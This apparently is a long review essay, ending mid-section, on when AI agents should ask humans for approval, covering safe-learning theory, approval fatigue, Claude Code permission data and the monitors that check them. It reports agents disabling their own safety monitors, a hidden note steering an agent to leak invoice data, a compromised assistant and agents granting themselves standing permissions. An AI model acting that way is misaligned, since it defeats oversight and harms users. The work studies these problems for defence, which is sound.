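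This works only if the agent can recover from every loss. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. The agent can't tell them apart in advance, so it can only guess.

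Most theory rules out such problems by assuming that the agent can always get back to any state, or that someone resets the world from time to time. Some definitions of regret also fail to count the damage, because they compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. In Hell every action earns 0, so an agent there counts as doing as well as possible.

### Right answers or "I don't know"

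*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard. For each case, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then observes the answer. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also be limited, even if an adversary picks the cases.

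The simplest method starts with a list of every rule that could be true. If all the remaining rules give the same answer for a case, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know", learns the correct answer, and crosses out the rules that got it wrong. Each question removes at least one rule, so a learner with $|H|$ possible rules asks at most $|H|-1$ questions.

In one of the paper's examples, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With three regulars, Al, Bob and Cy, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Suppose Bob is the instigator and Cy is the peacemaker.

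| Who is in the bar | Pairs that predict a fight | Owner's prediction | Result | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0 of 6 | no fight | no fight | 6 |
| Al | 2 of 6 | "I don't know" | no fight | 4 |
| Al and Bob | 1 of 4 | "I don't know" | fight | 1 |
| Bob and Cy | 0 of 1 | no fight | no fight | 1 |

Two questions were enough here, and the owner would never need more than five. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 89 questions to predict what will happen in all 1,024 groups.

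Other kinds of rule require far more questions. Suppose a deletion is acceptable only if the file meets certain conditions, such as being old or backed up, and the agent doesn't know which of 20 candidate conditions matter. Li and colleagues note that the number of questions for such rules can grow like $2^{n/2}$ for $n$ conditions, which is about 1,000 for 20. If the agent is allowed to make mistakes, it can instead guess "not acceptable" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most $n+1$ times, or 21 here. Each mistake refuses an acceptable deletion, so none is irreversible, but the agent learns from a mistake only if the user points it out.

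An agent must also ask more questions when a reviewer's answers are inconsistent. If a reviewer approves the same action on some days and rejects it on others, Li and colleagues' method needs 185 answers to estimate the approval rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Li and colleagues designed their framework for exploration. In their navigation example, the agent provisionally assumes an unknown road has zero cost, which encourages it to try the road. When an effect could be irreversible, the agent should ask about it instead.

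### Why asking rarely can guarantee a catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do in the current situation. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability that action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

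$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

which is its chance of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe.

Small risks at each step lower a product much more than an average. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a high average, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. The paper therefore defines regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's, and requires the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as $T$ grows.

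The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and applies them elsewhere by assuming local generalisation:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

where $\pi$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. In other words, if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation $x'$, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. With $L=1$, a distance of 0.001 adds at most 0.1 percentage points.

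Even with this assumption, the first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In some environments, then, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. The only alternative is to keep asking at a constant rate.

The proof represents situations as points between 0 and 1 and divides that line into equal sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky action, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, with $L=1$. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of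 avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

### A mentor whose policy is learnable

The mentor in that proof follows no pattern. The second theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "delete files older than some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off deletes the newer of two files and keeps the older. The patternless mentors with 10,000 sections have a VC dimension of 10,000.

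If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated, the regret and the rate of asking approach zero as $T$ grows. If an adversary can choose the exact situations, the theorem instead requires the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, to be finite.

The algorithm has two parts. The first is a standard learning method called Hedge, which gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. The agent gets this feedback by asking the mentor at random moments. The second part is a check on the action Hedge proposes. The agent asks the mentor unless the mentor has chosen that action in a similar enough situation.

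The proof combines two limits. Hedge limits how many times the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the similarity check limits the added risk each time to $L$ times the largest distance that counts as similar. For longer runs, the agent uses a smaller distance, chosen so that the total added risk approaches zero without the agent asking at every step.

### When an action changes what comes next

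The 2024 paper compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't count the harm from the agent ending up in a worse situation. The 2025 paper extends the result to Markov decision processes in which the agent can't return from some states. It compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret increases at every later step.

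The rule for asking stays almost the same. A default learning algorithm proposes an action. If the mentor took that action in response to an earlier question about an unfamiliar state, and that state is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks and does what the mentor would do. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning.

To prove that this works, Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts. One measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the other how much worse its actions are in those states. A single wrong action can leave the agent in worse states for the rest of the run, so the total can reach $T+1$ times the regret from the catastrophe problem. Because that regret shrinks as $T$ grows, the total grows more slowly than $T$. The agent therefore gets nearly as much reward per step as the mentor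 while asking less and less often, with no resets. Plaut and colleagues suggest that this may be the first formal proof that an agent can achieve this in an unknown and unbounded environment where errors can be irreparable.

The familiarity radius is $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The limit on the number of questions grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table ignores constant factors, so its question counts show only the rough scale.

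| Dimensions | Radius for a million steps | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 (3%) | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 (10%) | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 (53%) | $10^{44}$ |

The agent asks less often over longer runs, but the total number of questions keeps rising. In one dimension, it asks about a million questions in a run of 100 million steps.

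With more dimensions, the agent asks more often and is also less careful about what counts as familiar. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.28 covers more than a quarter of the range, yet the agent still asks at about half of all steps. It asks this often because the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At a spacing of 0.1, covering a line takes about 10 examples, while covering a ten-dimensional cube takes about 10 billion.

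The safety guarantee also weakens as the number of dimensions grows. If $L$ and the VC dimension are both 1 and other factors are ignored, the limit on the total added risk over a million steps is about 0.44 in one dimension and 7.4 in ten. A risk can't exceed 1, so the ten-dimensional limit offers no protection for a run of that length.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't need to measure similarity. It keeps a large collection of world models and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. At every step it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

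Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to a model in which deleting a branch is harmless, 7% to one in which it wastes an hour, and 3% to one in which it ends all future reward. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent considers only the first two models and may delete the branch. With $\beta = 0.98$, it considers all three, so deletion has a worst-case value of zero.

To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by probability, and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero.

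They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event. The event must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect, but nobody has to describe it or know that it is bad. The proof uses a world model that matches reality until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. The agent can't rule this model out before the event, because until then its predictions are the same as the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps considering this model and expects the worst from causing the event.

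The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the probability the agent initially gave to that model. If $w_E$ is one in a million, being 99% sure requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Such an agent would take very unlikely disasters into account in everything it did. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start can help by raising the model's probability before the agent takes over.

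This theorem is about events, so it comes closer to measuring outcome novelty than a distance between states does. But the agent avoids harmless unprecedented events as much as harmful ones, and the theorem offers no protection once an event has a precedent. If someone has already deleted a branch without trouble, "a branch is deleted" has a precedent, although "a colleague loses a week's work" may not. The agent is also impractical to compute unless its collection of models is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how many questions it asks before asking becomes rare.

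### When nobody is available to answer

Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. At each step, the agent either acts by following a policy it learned earlier or abstains for a reward of 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent sees the result only if it acts. The reward for acting is positive in a central, fully familiar situation and changes gradually with distance from it.

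The algorithm divides situations into small bins. The agent always abstains in bins more than about $\ln T$ from the centre, where $T$ is the number of steps, so the cutoff is roughly 14 for a million steps. In closer bins it acts until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful, and then abstains there permanently. If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret approaches zero.

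This agent learns by causing limited damage, which may be acceptable for a clumsy movement but not for a deleted file. Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero, because the agent has nowhere safe to start learning.

Newer theory still studies learners that get no feedback when they abstain. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives a method that learns only from its mistakes, and *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) includes a version of its algorithm for similarly limited feedback. Both limit the number of errors, so they don't address cases where a single error does irreparable damage.

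Language models can abstain to some extent without these methods. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test of 12 models on 144 simulated tasks using software tools. One prompt told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, this prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. The test didn't compare these prompts with a general instruction to be careful, so the option to quit may not explain the whole gain.

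### From the theorems to working agents

The guarantees in the two papers by Plaut and colleagues require the agent to measure similarity perfectly, and existing detectors are far from doing so. Plaut reports an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Several standard methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, including an ensemble, were no better at choosing when to ask for help than a random choice at the start of each level.

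One of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, so the agent was more likely to have received help the longer it took. This worked only because running to the wall did no harm. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh et al., 2024) found that methods based on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had already made mistakes. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin, so those methods couldn't detect that it had moved.

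Even a good measure of similarity between states could miss an unfamiliar side effect. A folder that contains .env.old looks much like other folders in which a mentor has deleted old files, so the agent would probably delete the file without asking. Whether that is harmless or disastrous depends on whether another copy of the passwords exists, which may barely change the description of the folder. This breaks the assumption of local generalisation, and the 2024 paper proves that without this assumption the problem can be unsolvable, even for a learnable mentor.

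Plaut and colleagues respond that a suitable description of the state would place the two folders far apart. In their example, a good description would treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray as very different if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm. But whoever designs the description has to know where the risk jumps, and nobody knows this in advance for an unfamiliar effect. Comparing predicted outcomes as well as states would help if the agent's world model predicted the loss of the last copy.

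Realistic state spaces are also very large. With 1,000 dimensions, which is modest for a neural network's internal representation, the formula implies that the agent would ask a question at more than 99% of a million steps. This is a worst case for an agent that starts with no knowledge, unlike a language model, which already knows a great deal. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, but they don't prove by how much, and they say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

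Finally, the theory treats the mentor as the standard of correct behaviour. If the mentor has only a 40% chance of avoiding catastrophe during a run, an agent with the same chance has no regret. Plaut and colleagues assume in both papers that the mentor's answer depends only on the situation, so the thousandth answer is as careful as the first. Their mentor also chooses an action independently, whereas a reviewer sees the agent's proposal and can approve it without considering alternatives.

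## Why do people approve harmful requests, and what makes them notice?

Real reviewers are far less reliable than the mentor the theory assumes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment that existed only for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company running the study recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

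Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that can replace human approval in Claude Code blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of session length. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer has at work, because the code wasn't theirs and losing it wouldn't have harmed them. A laboratory study reviewed in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) suggests that this matters. Participants saw a security warning while logging into a bank's website. Overall, 53% ignored it, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted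 to finish the task. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too low for people working on their own projects.

The fall from 17% to 5% could also reflect differences between testers rather than a change in their behavior over time. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who approve everything immediately get through more prompts than those who read each one, so the group with 50 or more prompts may contain more testers who don't read them. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did so.

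### Why users reject more plans than permissions

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer will still approve 99.9% of them. The experiment is stronger evidence because every tester should have refused the swapped command.

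Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, since plans arrive rarely and describe the work in ordinary language.

But a plan also contains more to object to. If users objected to 3% of individual steps, and their objections were independent, they would reject a 16-step plan 39% of the time without paying any more attention to each step. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started, and users often reject one just because they want a different approach. Few of those rejections may be about safety. Users who ask for a plan may also be more inclined to check things. To separate these explanations, an experiment could show some people a dangerous step within a plan and others the same step in a single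 prompt.

Close attention to plans could weaken the later checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer who thinks this way has little reason to read the approval prompts that follow. This is risky because plans often leave out side effects. A plan might reasonably include "delete the old branches," but the developer learns which branches the agent means only when the command appears.

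### Would fewer prompts make people more careful?

Suppose a session contains 80 routine prompts followed by one dangerous one. At the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer has about a 5% chance of catching it. If software approved nine in ten of the routine commands, the reviewer would reach the dangerous one after 8 prompts and have about a 17% chance of catching it. The software might also approve some dangerous commands by mistake, and the reviewer would never see those.

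| Routine prompts shown first | Dangerous commands that reach the reviewer | Stopped by the reviewer, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 50 |
| 8 | 100% | 170 |
| 8 | 70% | 119 |
| 8 | 29% | 49 |

Removing routine prompts more than triples the number of dangerous commands the reviewer stops, and it still helps if the software wrongly approves up to about 70% of the dangerous commands. This assumes that the earlier prompts cause the low catch rate. If the cause is instead the hours people have worked, or a group of reviewers who click quickly, removing prompts will change little.

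Even a 17% catch rate is low. In the earlier deletion example, asking a reviewer who catches 5% of bad effects is never worthwhile, and asking one who catches 17% is worthwhile only when the effect has a 0.59% to 1.07% chance of being unacceptable.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes close to testing the assumption. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. One group approved or refused all 18. For a second group, a language model approved 8 of the harmless actions, and people decided on the other 10, including all 7 that overstepped.

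The second group saw far fewer routine prompts but did no better. It blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided on everything. This counts against the idea that removing any routine prompt sharpens attention. The result may not hold in long sessions, because 18 prompts take only a few minutes and Anthropic's lowest catch rate came after 50 prompts.

Yan's participants also distinguished between actions. Among those who decided on every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, 35% allowed the assistant to delete an old timesheet permanently, and 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged each action by whether it looked helpful. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, since users can be happy with an action they didn't request.

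A third group first chose "always", "never" or "ask" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, against 40% in the group that decided on every action. The two percentages cover different mixes of people, because anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompt. But the third group also blocked the smallest share of excessive actions overall. Yan doesn't establish why, but people who have set rules may feel that they have already made the important decision.

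Interviews suggest that habit and pressure matter more over a working day. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review when rushed. One had refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

### What older warnings taught people to ignore

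Early Android phones listed an app's permissions on a screen before installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, about 17% looked at the permissions when they installed an app. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know that the screen listed permissions. About 90% of apps triggered these permission warnings, and three participants said they used to look at them but had stopped.

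Looking at a permission request didn't guarantee that people understood it. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three questions about permissions correctly. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Of those asked about it, 32% thought it let an app charge their credit card, and 35% knew it let an app place calls. An agent that describes an unfamiliar effect by its nearest category could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

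People do heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users ignored between 7% and 70% of them, depending on the type. The lowest rate was for Firefox's warnings about malicious software, which are almost always right. The highest was for Chrome's warnings that it couldn't verify a site's identity, which often appear because a harmless site is badly set up. Among these Chrome warnings, users clicked through the most common error 82% of the time, and about half of those who did so took no more than 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates came up less often. Users clicked through those 57% of the time and took about a second longer.

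Requiring more clicks to dismiss a browser warning didn't seem to deter people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, but Chrome users bypassed the warning more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when a warning appears, and that further clicks rarely change it. A second "Are you sure?" prompt from an agent would probably have little effect too.

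Repetition itself weakens people's response to warnings. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) summarises a brain-imaging study in which the response to a warning had already weakened by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people also heeded warnings less over three weeks, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. At the end, nearly 80% of people who saw the changing warnings were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of those who saw static ones, according to the Fox School of Business. An agent could reserve a different appearance for approval requests about effects it has never asked about before, so that they don't look like earlier requests.

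Hospitals have the same problem on a larger scale. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* counted 600,452 alarms from patient monitors in one intensive-care unit over 31 days, about one per occupied bed every 88 seconds. Staff acted on 5% of them. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* describes how staff exposed to many alarms become desensitised and may respond late or not at all. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths.

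The comparison is limited because a patient can deteriorate while a nurse ignores an alarm, whereas an agent waiting for approval does nothing while its user ignores the prompt. The danger with agents is that users answer without thinking, and a user who wants the work finished has a reason to answer "yes".

### People who check and still miss the problem

Inattention explains only some of the failures. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) actively supervised an agent, running tests and inspecting its output. They still missed hidden defects when they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed them, or misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, though the share of defects they found varied widely.

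People are even worse at noticing that an agent is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an assistant the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job application distorted the assistant's advice about whom to hire. Although 75% of participants felt confident that they could spot the risks of AI, only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Technical experts were often more easily fooled, because they trusted the assistant's process and paid less attention to what it produced. The warnings that worked best interrupted people and were easy to verify.

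A clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of agents' step-by-step records. People missed errors in the usual lists of steps. A redesigned display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong, possibly because it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had supposedly met, and some of the ticks were incorrect.

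### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

A user may read an entire approval prompt and still be unable to tell what the command will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reported problems. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command whose effect the user couldn't work out. A few reports involved both.

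One of their examples comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user wants to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex asks permission to run a shell script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement, and searches for the result. The script changes only one word, but the user has to read a small program to find that out. Short commands can be worse. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

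People who lose files are more likely to post about it than people whose approval prompts worked, so these reports show how badly approval can fail but not how often. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, it was at least partly permanent in 40%.

They propose letting the agent run the command first, then asking the user about the result. They built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It lists every file that a command created, changed or deleted, however the command was written, and either the agent or the user can undo the changes. This suits unfamiliar effects well because the list includes changes to files even if nobody anticipated them.

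The team tested it on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command also did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. After seeing the list of changes, Claude Code undid the damage in 8 tasks without being told to look for any. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as part of the job. In one of these, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but took this for normal behaviour. The user could still have rejected the changes, but no people took part, so the test doesn't show whether a user would have done so.

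The method also interrupts users less often. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and completed almost all the tasks either way. But some effects can't be held in a separate area. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS still asks before it allows access to sensitive places. It also covers only files on the user's own machine, so an email or a deletion on a shared server takes effect at once. For such actions, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the prompt should show whether the user could recover from a mistake.

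### Stating the consequence of an action

Some requests look harmless even to a reviewer who fully understands the command, because the harm depends on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to check a company's invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request reveals that it breaks the user's restriction.

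The proposed approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, repeats the user's original instruction word for word and shows the exact action that will run. A single statement above the buttons links the action to earlier events. In the invoice case, the reviewer reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer makes that judgement.

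Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others. The first was a plain prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's instruction and a full chronological log of events. The log contained every fact on the new screen, so comparing those two screens measures the value of organising the facts.

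The study had 80 volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 assigned to each version. Each person made 12 decisions, 6 of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Questions about the situation answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
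| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. It is uncertain whether the consequence statement reduced harmful approvals more than the log did. After adjusting for task type, task length and decision order, Hossain and colleagues estimate a further reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. There is slightly stronger evidence that the statement saved time compared with the log, about 5 seconds per decision.

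Better decisions took more effort. Participants took twice as long with the consequence statement as with a plain prompt, and rated the work as much more demanding (43 on a 100-point scale, compared with 27). They also refused more harmless requests. Whether the statement is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful in the deletion example, where a good deletion saves 10 minutes and a bad one loses 1,000. With the study's error rates and times, each question is worth about 3.3 minutes with a plain prompt, 4.8 with the log and 5.5 with the consequence statement. The plain prompt does better than the statement only when fewer than about 0.3% of requests are harmful.

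That calculation probably overstates how well all four versions would work in practice, because half the requests in the study were harmful and participants had good reason to stay alert. Even with the plain prompt, they refused 45% of the harmful requests, while Anthropic's testers, who saw one harmful request among many routine commands, refused 13.6%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but Hossain and colleagues also expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend varying the frequency of violations in future studies.

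The statement also didn't help in the most complex cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the statement, the same number as with the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram instead.

### When the monitor answers "unknown"

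In the user study, the statements were always correct. A working system would have to produce them itself, so Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this. It records what the agent's tools do and ignores the agent's own account. When the agent makes a new file, the monitor assumes that the file may contain data from everything the agent used to make it. It then compares the proposed action with the user's restrictions and returns one of three verdicts: "allowed", "violation", or "unknown" if its record of the file's history is incomplete.

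The team tested the monitor without human reviewers. Of 120 harmful actions, it identified 107 as violations, labeled 6 unknown and missed 7. Of 120 harmless ones, it wrongly flagged 5 and labeled 2 unknown. Blocking both violations and unknowns reduced the number of runs in which a harmful action took effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

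When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record and blocked unresolved cases, the share of harmless tasks completed dropped to 77%. They propose sending these cases to a person instead, with a note of which evidence is missing. That would reserve the reviewer's attention for questions the software can't settle, and stating the gap openly is less likely to mislead than a confident summary. They haven't tested how well people answer such questions.

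The monitor returns "unknown" when it lacks evidence about the past, not when nobody has decided whether the effect is acceptable. If the record is complete and no restriction mentions the effect, the verdict is "allowed", so the monitor has the same gap as SafePred's list of rules. To escalate an unfamiliar effect, the monitor would need another verdict for when it has complete evidence about an action that the user has neither permitted nor forbidden.

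## How far does one approval extend to later actions?

When a reviewer approves an unfamiliar effect, the agent must decide which later actions the approval covers. If it covers only that one action, the agent will ask again about each similar action, and the reviewer will tire. If it covers a broad class, such as all deletions, effects that the user never considered will count as approved. A standing permission is an approval that covers future actions of a described kind, so the agent doesn't need to ask again.

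In the earlier deletion example, a standing permission is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 900 of the actions it covers are unacceptable. Skipping 900 one-minute questions saves 900 minutes. If one of those deletions is bad, repairing it takes 1,000 minutes, and the reviewer would have had a 90% chance of preventing it, so the expected loss from not asking is also 900 minutes.

### Rules that allow almost anything

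Many programmers choose very broad permissions. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allow every shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these two percentages are of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of rule-writers who had allowed almost anything is either about 97% or about 48%. Sixty-two percent of users had either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

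An approval rule that names a command allows any effect the command might have. A user who allows Python because the agent keeps running harmless tests has also allowed a Python script that empties a folder. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores broad rules like this one but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Even a narrow rule can cover an unfamiliar effect. In one of the YoloFS tests, a formatter deleted documentation.

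Software that judges permission can also interpret a user's words too broadly. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its auto-mode classifier had let through and found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had approved. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. It also treated a single earlier approval of a similar action as general approval. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The evidence about misjudged approvals probably comes from only about nine cases, since the classifier missed 17% of 52 real examples.

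In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs. The agents may have been following instructions too zealously, but the company hasn't ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

### "No need to check with me"

An agent that keeps notes between sessions can write itself a standing permission that its user never meant to give. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 small coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file or revoking an unused development token. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to ask, using one of six wordings. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

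The team loaded these notes into new sessions with simulated tasks. A language model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10, and those of the later tasks at 9. In 200 scenarios, inspecting the details would reveal a reason to check with the user. The agent's instructions still told it to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

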